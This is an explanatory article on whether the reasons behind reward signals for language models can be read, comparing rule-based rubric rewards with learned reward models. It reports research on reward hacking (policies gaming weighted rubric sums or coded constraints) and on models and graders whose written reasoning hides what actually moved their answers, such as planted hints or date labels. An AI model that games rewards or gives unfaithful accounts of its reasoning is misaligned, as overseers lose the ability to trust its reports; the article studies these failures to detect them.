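# Can one see why a response was rewarded? Rule-based rewards compared with learned reward models

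## What does it mean to know why a response was rewarded?

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, then learns from examples to answer requests. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy comes to do more of whatever earns a high reward, including things that nobody meant to reward.

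Developers commonly reward open-ended writing, which has no answer key, in one of two ways. A learned reward model is a second language model, trained on records of which responses people preferred, that returns a single score and no text. A rule-based reward uses a grader, usually another language model but sometimes a few lines of code, to check the response against named criteria. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained OpenAI models partly on such criteria, for example that a refusal should not be judgmental.

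Rule-based rewards have a reputation for being legible, meaning that a person can read and check the reasons for a reward, while learned reward models are seen as opaque. Whether these reputations are deserved depends on what it takes to know why a response was rewarded.

### From a preference to a number

Learned reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the policy against that reward model.

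OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, with a learned reward model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to label responses. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a six-billion-parameter reward model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy to increase this number, less a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

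A reward model is an ordinary language model in which a small linear layer replaces the usual final layer that predicts the next word. The new layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single score. Because this score covers the whole response, someone who knows that a response scored well still does not know which sentence helped.

The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

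$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that A is preferred. If we add 5 to both scores, A has 7.0 and B has 6.0, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. Because only the difference matters, a score of 7.0 is neither high nor low until one knows what other responses to the same prompt would get. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point by convention, so they shifted all the scores to make answers written by their labelers average zero.

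Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the responses that people chose tend to get the higher scores. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose A in the example, the penalty is about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is about 1.31, and the next adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's. The calculation uses only the two scores and the labeler's choice, not the reason for that choice.

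The reason for a reward doesn't appear in the data either. A preference record usually holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The same text warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and the resulting record looks the same as one from a labeler who carefully checked the facts. When Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses to requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Those annotators may have wanted to give the user a concrete next step, or they may simply have recognised the number. The comparison is the same in either case, so a reward model fitted to it cannot distinguish "offer practical help" from "give this American number".

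InstructGPT's labelers did record something closer to reasons, on a form that covered, among other things, whether a response contained made-up facts or gave harmful advice. But the formula for fitting the reward model used only which response was chosen and which was rejected. The labelers also disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons, and the formula left out whatever considerations divided them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Its score reflects whatever influenced people's choices on the examples they saw.

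There is a good reason for this omission. RLHF was developed for goals that are hard to specify, and Lambert notes how often people find their preferences hard to put into words. For example, people can often tell which of two condolence letters is better without being able to write the rule. RLHF can use that ability because it asks only for the choice, and a method that asks for the rule first may lose it. The case for rule-based rewards therefore has to be that losing the reasons outweighs this benefit, or that one can now record the reasons and still use people's unstated judgment.

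### The claim for readable rewards

Researchers who build rule-based rewards contrast them sharply with learned reward models, which they describe as opaque. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, write that the usual ways of learning from preferences fold many considerations into one overall judgment, "obscuring what drives the resulting reward". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on checklists for medical and scientific questions and call their approach a "transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling". A rubric, in this literature, is a set of criteria, usually weighted, for one prompt or a whole domain. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) calls the learned score a black box and the written criteria "inherently interpretable and editable", and *CDRRM* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction.

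People who depend on learned reward models also complain that they are opaque. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write that "we often don't deeply understand what the RM [reward model] is actually rewarding". They describe rubrics written by people as "interpretable and steerable by construction". But a readable criterion can be a poor guide to what people want. They concede that such rubrics have been only slightly calibrated against a small set of human preferences, while reward models learn from preference data on a large scale.

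"By construction" is a strong phrase, since it implies that a reward is legible simply because its criteria are sentences people can read. Gaebler and colleagues also provide experimental evidence. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into several hundred separately scored criteria and combined the scores into a weighted sum. Then they changed the weights on liberal and conservative argumentation and fine-tuned three models on the responses that the altered reward ranked highest. All three models shifted in the intended political direction, even on topics absent from training.

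That is good evidence that changing the weights changes the policy's behavior, and that the criteria's names roughly describe what they reward. It is weaker evidence about why any single response was rewarded, because a criterion can push a policy the right way on average even if the grader sometimes marks it as met for a quite different reason.

### Four layers of an answer

Someone who asks why a response earned its reward could be asking for any of these:

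1. The text of the criteria: what should the response have done?
2. The verdicts: which criteria did the grader count as met?
3. The aggregation: how did those verdicts become one number?
4. The process inside the grader: what led it to each verdict?

Lambert reprints a rubric that illustrates the differences. The prompt comes from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world. One of the rubric's ten items requires exactly five distinct artifacts, and another requires that the response convey a sense of intrigue and mystery. Each item is tagged "Hard Rule" or "Principle" to mark its priority.

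When a response to the curator earns a high reward, anyone can read the ten criteria used to grade it. If the system records a verdict on each criterion, a reader could also learn that the grader counted the requirement of intrigue as met.

Aggregation takes more care. The tags indicate priority but supply no numbers, so somebody must still decide how many well-met principles make up for a missing artifact. Gunjal and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately and a fixed formula combined the results. In the second, the grader saw all the criteria at once, weighed them itself and returned a single overall rating. A person can redo the formula by hand but not the overall rating, because the grader never states how it traded one criterion against another. The overall rating gave better results, although Gunjal and colleagues credit explicit weights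 with "greater interpretability". Two rewards that use the same criteria can therefore differ in how much of the calculation a person can follow.

The process inside the grader is still unexplained. It is easy to check whether a response contains five items, but harder to tell why the grader marked it as intriguing. The grader may have responded to the choice of artifacts, a few atmospheric adjectives, or the length of the descriptions. The criterion states what the grader should have assessed and the verdict gives its conclusion, but neither shows what led from one to the other. The grader is also a large neural network, like the learned reward model whose opacity prompted the complaint. Criteria split one large opaque judgment into several smaller ones. This may be a considerable gain, because a narrow question leaves less room for irrelevant influences than a broad one, but the smaller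 judgments are still opaque.

This difficulty disappears in the extreme case where the only criterion is that the final answer match a known answer. A short program can then do the grading, and its steps fully explain the reward. Gunjal and colleagues treat this case as a rubric with a single item. The more judgment a criterion requires, the further a rule-based reward is from this extreme.

With a learned reward model, almost everything that determines the reward happens inside the network. There is no list of criteria, set of separate verdicts, or weighing that a reader could follow apart from the network's own computation. Labelers usually work from written guidelines, but the model learns only from the choices they make. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model.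 Reading either set of priorities would show what OpenAI asked of its labelers, but not what the reward model learned from their choices.

Proponents make claims about different layers. *Auto-Rubric* calls criteria interpretable and editable, which is a claim about their text and is hard to dispute. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) promises to expose "which rubrics fired and how much each contributed". This claim covers verdicts and aggregation, and a reader can verify it from stored numbers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, which is about how the grader reaches its verdict. It aims to derive the reward from an explicit reasoning process that follows inspectable principles. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third, because a grader could reach half its verdicts for reasons that nobody wrote down and still leave a complete table of criteria,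 verdicts and weights.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An obvious way to try to fill the gap is to ask the grader to explain its verdict. A language model can write a paragraph of explanation, and graders often do. Such a paragraph is called a rationale, and the problems with rationales predate language models.

*Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers picked the best-quality pair from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually all denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked about it directly.

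*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. If one of the shoppers had praised the finer knit of the right-hand pair, the reason would have been plausible, because a finer knit makes stockings better, but not faithful, because all four pairs had the same knit. Similarly, a grader might give the plausible but unfaithful reason that a response is well organised when the deciding factor was that it came first of two.

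Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading confuses introspection of a decision with knowledge of what caused it, so the study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. That may be right, but someone who inspects a reward wants to know the cause. If a response's position affected its score, it also affected the policy's training, even if the accompanying explanation was sincere and otherwise well informed.

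The researchers knew that the shoppers had missed something because the stockings were identical and they could count which pair people chose, not because they had studied the shoppers' answers. Jacovi and Goldberg turn this into a rule that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation on sight, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

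This risk arises easily with language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their explanations of their own answers as "plausible by default", but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, reports that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models and describes validating such tests as an open problem.

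The phrase "inherently interpretable" needs care. Years before anyone applied it to rubrics, Jacovi and Goldberg called inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example was attention, a component of language models. Many researchers had taken attention weights to show directly what a model was relying on, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. The phrase is harmless when it describes the text of a criterion, but it becomes a factual claim when it describes the reward that a grader computes with that criterion. That claim is probably true only to a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model is perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful it is, for which tasks and on which inputs. A grader's rationales might be dependable on whether a response names five artifacts and of very little use on whether it conveys intrigue.

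## How does a rule-based reward compute its score, and which steps can be read?

In OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, built by Mu and colleagues, a grader answers yes-or-no questions about a response, and a formula turns the answers into a number. The grader doesn't write reasons for its answers, so a reader can see only the answers and the formula, which explain much of the reward but not all of it.

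### From a safety policy to a weighted sum

The researchers already had a learned reward model, fitted to people's judgments of which responses were most helpful. They call it "helpful-only" because its training data contained no unsafe requests. The model therefore learned nothing about when to refuse, so the rules had to cover that.

The rule-based reward starts from two policies. A content policy sorts requests about four subjects (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) into categories, and a behavior policy assigns each category a type of response. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. A request to summarise a news story about a crime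 calls for an ordinary helpful answer.

The researchers then broke these policies into 21 propositions, each true or false of a given response. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's request or values. The researchers had noticed that language models classify more accurately when asked such specific questions than when rating a response against a whole policy. Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the request. A soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but the same advice counts as a flaw in a hard refusal.

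For each proposition, the grader receives a description, some examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The system records the probability of each word, so a response can score 0.9 for being judgmental. It also computes the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. It multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the results across the classes. A hard refusal gets 20 probabilities, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

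The total reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from the helpful-only reward model, each φ_i is one of the numbers just described, and w_i is its weight.

In the main experiments, the researchers fitted the weights to examples. They had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. Where the right answer was a hard refusal, the four were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that supplied the forbidden content. The rules put these in order: a clean refusal beats a judgmental one, which beats compliance. The researchers then searched for weights that made the total reward reproduce the order. For each pair in which response *a* should beat response *b*, the penalty is

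$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr)$$

which falls to zero once *a* leads by at least 1. With so few weights to set, the search takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### Two refusals, worked through

Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website, and the policy produces two refusals. Response A briefly apologises and says it can't help. Response B says it can't help, calls the request shameful and explains at some length why the user should reconsider. The numbers below are invented, and the example uses three propositions and no classes to keep the sum short.

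| Term | Weight | A | B | Contribution to A's lead | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | +0.47 | Proposition, probabilities, weight |
| States inability to comply | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 | Proposition, probabilities, weight |
| Judgmental | −2.0 | 0.02 | 0.90 | +1.76 | Proposition, probabilities, weight |
| Rule-based part | | 1.44 | −0.81 | +2.25 | The whole calculation |
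| Helpful-only score | | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.80 | Only the two scores |
| Total | | 1.74 | 0.29 | +1.45 | The addition |

Response A wins by 1.45, and the table shows most of the reason. B lost 1.76 relative to A because the grader considered it judgmental, and another 0.47 because it lacked an apology. The helpful-only model scored B higher by 0.80, but the table doesn't show why. The model may have responded to B's length, to its engagement with the user, or to something nobody would think of. The table doesn't explain the grader's 0.90 either, but a reader knows which question the grader was answering and can check the answer against B.

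The rule weights depend partly on the helpful-only model, which is opaque. Suppose the weight on judgmental language were −1 instead of −2. The rule-based part would then favour A by 1.37, but the total lead would be only 0.57 because the helpful-only model favours B. The pair would incur a penalty of 0.43 for falling short of the required margin, so the fitting procedure would adjust the weights to increase the lead. If the helpful-only model had scored the two refusals equally, the lead of 1.37 would have cleared the margin and a weight of −1 would have been enough. The −2 therefore reflects both how bad judgmental language is under the policy and how strongly the helpful-only model favours B. With a different helpful-only model, the same rules could produce different weights.

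In the real system, the five classes complicate the calculation further, because judgmental language changes the "judgmental" number and also makes the "unacceptable" class, which has its own weight, more probable. A single weight therefore doesn't show how much the judgmental language lowered the score. To find that out, one has to change the grader's answer about judgmental language and recompute everything that depends on it, which is easy to do.

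The rules also don't affect which of two responses scores higher when both have the same proposition values. If the policy writes two brief, polite refusals with identical values, and the helpful-only model gives them 0.30 and 0.50, the second gets the higher reward for reasons that nobody can read. This will probably happen more often as training succeeds, because more of the policy's refusals will satisfy the propositions.

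### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three models. They trained the first with only the helpful-only reward. For the second, they added safety data from annotators who knew the policies well and had labelled similar prompts for months. For the third, they used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
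|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only if both are. The policy trained on human data was the safest, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The rule-trained policy was slightly less safe but almost never refused such requests. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from outside OpenAI, labeled 95.2% of the rule-trained policy's responses safe, against 98.8% for the policy trained on human data and 85.7% for the helpful-only policy.

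The human-data policy in this comparison was a second attempt, because the first refused every permitted request in the evaluation. The researchers traced the fault to the preference data, where only a third of the prompts that should have been answered came with an example of a refusal marked as bad. They discovered this only after the trained policy failed, and then had to repair the data and train again.

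These results show that the rules work, but not whether the grader's verdicts are right. The researchers checked the verdicts against 518 responses they had labelled by hand. Their largest grader agreed with the labels 93.6% of the time on average, ranging from 82.9% on whether a response fully complied to 99.6% on whether it used threatening language. These figures may slightly overstate the grader's accuracy, since the researchers had used the same responses to tune its instructions.

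The smallest grader tested was right only 43.8% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Yet with weights fitted to its numbers, the total reward placed a flawed response above the ideal one in only 5.2% of the comparisons for hard refusals. Presumably the fitted weights exploited patterns in the grader's numbers, even though those numbers were a poor guide to the propositions they were named after. For requests that deserved an answer, however, the error rate was 32.7%. A reward can therefore rank responses well even when most of the verdicts behind it are wrong, so anyone relying on the table of verdicts has to check the verdicts directly.

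Making the reward more readable may lower F1 only slightly, or not at all. In one experiment on a smaller policy, the researchers removed the opaque term from the sum by dropping the helpful-only score for safety prompts, and F1 fell from 94.1% to 92.7%. In another, they kept that score but replaced the fitted weights with round numbers chosen by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, and F1 was 93.1%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly a point, so the differences may be due to chance. Both experiments concerned refusals, though, where a list of propositions covers most of what matters. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with something like essay quality, and suggest leaving that part to a reward model trained on human preferences.

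Rules lose most of their readability if developers use them to label training data for a reward model instead of computing the reward from them directly. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate pairs of responses on five safety rules, picked for each pair from a pool of 100. They marked the response with the higher average as preferred and trained a reward model on these labels. One can read the rules and inspect the labels, but the policy's reward comes from the trained model, which returns a single number, as InstructGPT's reward model does. Mu and colleagues deliberately avoided training a reward model on their rules because some of the behavior that the rules specify might be lost in training.

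### One verdict per criterion, or one score for everything

Instead of reusing a fixed list, Gunjal and colleagues gave every prompt its own rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. When the grader judges each criterion separately, which they call explicit aggregation, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

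$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, ŷ is the response, and c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They phrased pitfalls positively, so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

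One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three important criteria cover the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, the steps of the calculation, and accurate use of the patient's data. The rubric also has one optional criterion and one pitfall criterion about the dangers of correcting too fast. The weights add up to 5.3.

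A response that does everything except recommend a dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another response recommends the right dose but skips the steps of the calculation and doesn't use the patient's data. It scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. The formula gives a higher score to the response that never answers the question. This is a serious fault, but anyone with the rubric and a calculator can find it and see that a larger weight on the dose would fix this case.

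The calculation is this clear because each verdict is either 0 or 1. If the grader instead scores how fully a response meets each criterion, the weights become harder to interpret. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader can correctly tell good responses from bad on every criterion and still leave a wider gap between their scores on some criteria than on others. Say the grader's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another. With equal weights, the first criterion affects the total four times as much as the second. The same caution applies to the probabilities in OpenAI's system. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 avoids the problem but creates many ties between responses.

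In what the researchers call implicit aggregation, the grader sees the importance labels and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically" and return an object with a single entry, the rating. If the response about bicarbonate gets a 7, a reader cannot tell whether the grader detected the missing dose, treated it as minor, or deducted points for something outside the rubric. The grader also determines how much the labels count. In one of the researchers' tests, a policy trained on rubrics without the labels scored 38.8% on a set of medical prompts, and one trained with them scored 37.2%, so an "Essential" label beside a criterion may have had little effect.

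Gunjal and colleagues tested the implicit variant on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They report a gain of up to 31% over a grader that rates responses without a rubric. The gain over explicit aggregation seems to have been small. A secondary summary of their conference paper gives overall scores of 31.2 for implicit aggregation, 29.7 for explicit aggregation and 25.5 for rating without a rubric. These scores are best treated as approximate, because they imply a gain of only 22% over rating without a rubric.

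A later experiment found a larger difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and varied only the aggregation, not the wording of the criteria. It measured coverage as the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. It measured appropriateness as the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. A language model scored both.

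| Aggregation of the same criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum (explicit) | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Single overall score (implicit) | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |

The weighted sum did worst because it lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere, as in the bicarbonate example. This is a form of reward hacking. A grader that judges the response as a whole can still give it a low score for the missed decision, despite the easy points.

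The last row suggests that developers can get most of the benefit while keeping some of the verdicts. For this row, the experimenters sorted the criteria into a few groups, such as the steps of an emergency assessment, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. A reader can still see which groups passed and which failed. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 10.7 points of appropriateness that separate the explicit variant from the implicit one. In science, however, neither grouping the criteria as originally worded nor using a single score recovered more than 3.2 points.

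A single score hides the individual verdicts and makes it harder to work out from many gradings what any one criterion contributed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses a grader that compares two responses on a whole rubric at once. In its simplified model, the verdict depends on the difference in quality on the criterion of interest, weighted by that criterion's share of the total, plus the combined difference on all the other criteria, which can reinforce, cancel or reverse the effect of the first. With K equally weighted criteria, one overall comparison carries roughly 1/K² as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about 1% for a rubric of ten items.

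One reason to ask for a single score is to save tokens, since separate verdicts usually mean separate calls to the grader. But a grader can also read the whole rubric at once and return a verdict on each item. *MatrixReward* (2026) tried this with pairs of responses. Policies trained on separate calls averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks. With one call per pair, the average was 62.23 and the grader used 74% fewer tokens, so most of the saving is available without losing the verdicts. However, verdicts from one call may be less independent than they look. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main runs because of halo effects, in which a good or bad impression on one point colours the assessment of the others.

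### Criteria that code can check

Code can check some criteria without a grader, such as a user's request for fewer than 200 words. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trains models on constraints like this, each with its own checking function, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. A person who doubts a verdict can rerun the function on the stored response and get the same answer, whereas rerunning a language model would only produce another verdict. They can also read the function line by line to see, for instance, whether it counted a hyphenated word as one word or two.

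Code can be readable and still be wrong. A typical checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, tidies its format and compares it with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes false positives, which reward incorrect responses, from false negatives, which reject correct ones. Both happen in practice. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability varied by 41 points across widely used checkers, a large spread for software valued for giving definite answers. Most of the trouble came from how the checkers handled spaces and line breaks, rather than how they interpreted mathematical notation. The auditors could trace the errors to particular operations, which no one can do with a grader's score of 0.90 for "judgmental".

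Code also lets people re-examine old rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 records in which a program had earned a reward but failed further tests. About 48% of the programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others included acceptable programs that a defective extra test had rejected and programs that had run out of time. Telling these cases apart required the stored programs and runnable tests.

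Rule-based rewards are limited because code can check so little. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found that responses can satisfy the coded constraints and still fail to answer the request. To cover more than code can check, *VerIF* (2025) uses code for constraints such as length and a language model for those such as style, then averages or multiplies the two results. A reader can trace a failure on length to a line of code, but a failure on style comes with only a criterion and a verdict, and the reader would have to prompt the language model for its reasons.

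## Do a grader's written reasons reflect what moved its score?

Many rubric systems make the grader write a reason beside each verdict. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, does this with a separate grader call for each criterion. But it describes such explanations as post-hoc rationalizations, or justifications for a decision already made, and warns that they do not replace human review. Experiments on graders mostly support the warning. Researchers typically change a detail that shouldn't matter, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the written reason mentions the detail.

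### Where the suspicion comes from

The warning comes from work on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), biased models towards particular answers and found that the models wrote reasoning that justified those answers without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put the answer in the prompt as a hint. Models trained to reason at length often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

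Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found similar behavior without planting anything. They asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers, for example whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first question it compared hemispheres, but for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Models seem to lean towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then find arguments to fit. The share of pairs showing this pattern ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

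### Swapping the labels

Graders are easy to test because a researcher can keep the responses fixed and change only what the prompt says about them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset of questions and explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. For each pair, a grader picked the better response and briefly gave its reason. The prompt also included an invented label for each response. For example, it might say that the first "was written recently (in 2025)" and that the second dated from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. Other labels attributed the responses to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

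On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72 times out of 100 when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first response only 42 times. The answers were identical in both runs, so the verdict depended on the labels in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. The true number may be higher, because 30 is a net difference. It would also be 30 if 35 verdicts had switched toward the newer date and 5 toward the older one.

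Neither GPT-4o nor the other grader tested mentioned the dates or any other label in its reasons, in any condition. They wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. In each of those 30 or more pairs, GPT-4o justified choosing one answer in the first run and the other in the second, and a reader could not have told from either justification that a date was involved.

Relying on the date might be reasonable for factual questions, since a newer answer is more likely to be up to date, but the date should then have appeared in the grader's written reasons. This justification is weaker for short stories, where GPT-4o still favoured the newer label by 16 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured stories labelled as human over stories labelled as machine-written, by 16 and 22 points respectively. Some of the other shifts were only 3 or 4 points, which could easily be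 chance with 100 pairs.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. As the rows below show, the size of the shift was only loosely related to the rate of acknowledgment.

| Grader | Material | Label | Net shift (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
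| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Unlike the other graders, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged factual answers. Their verdicts still shifted about as much as those of graders that never mentioned it, so acknowledging the influence evidently didn't remove it. But about half of these reasons did at least show the reader that the date had come up.

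The ethnicity labels show that a mention is weak evidence too. Gemma and Qwen often referred to these labels, but their verdicts hardly shifted on net. Some of the references may only have identified a response, since the study counted any explicit reference to the label. Verdicts could also have shifted in both directions and cancelled out. Even so, an auditor who searched the reasons for suspicious mentions would have investigated Qwen over ethnicity, which had little net effect on its verdicts, and cleared Claude 3 Haiku over dates, which did affect its verdicts.

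A grader that mentions a label when judging one kind of material may not mention it when judging another. With short stories, Gemma's rate of mentioning dates fell from 46% to zero and Qwen's from 57% to 5%, while their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. Averaged over all the graders and labels, verdicts shifted more for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18), and the graders mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). This is a problem for rubrics, because developers need a language model as grader mainly for subjective criteria. Gender labels, however, moved verdicts by at most 6 points and in no consistent direction.

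### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also looked for the opposite mismatch, in which the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't. In most of their tests, a language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of one document, so that neither was really better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other by an older type of summarising program. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries with and without the labels.

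Even when the labels left the verdict alone, the explanations changed a great deal. For two graders, Mistral and Llama, roughly 25% to 43% of these explanations used language that fitted the label, against 10% or less for the other three. The overall amount of rewriting is harder to pin down. The researchers convert each explanation into a vector and measure the distance between two explanations as

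$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

where θ is the angle between the vectors. Identical explanations score 0 and unrelated ones should score around 0.5, but the reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81, which is implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict. They may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the researchers also define.

The study also compares three grading procedures. In the first, the grader gives a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, the grader is prompted to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the grader writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, before giving a verdict. It may not edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone.

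To test the procedures, the researchers either padded one of the two summaries with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing its content. The ranges below cover the five graders.

| Procedure | Verdicts moved by padding | Explanations echoing padding | Verdicts moved by tone | Explanations echoing tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11% | 30–55% | 4–11% | 48–67% |
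| Named criteria | 9–14% | 48–70% | 8–14% | 50–70% |
| Evidence fixed first | 0–2% | 15–26% | 0–2% | 18–26% |

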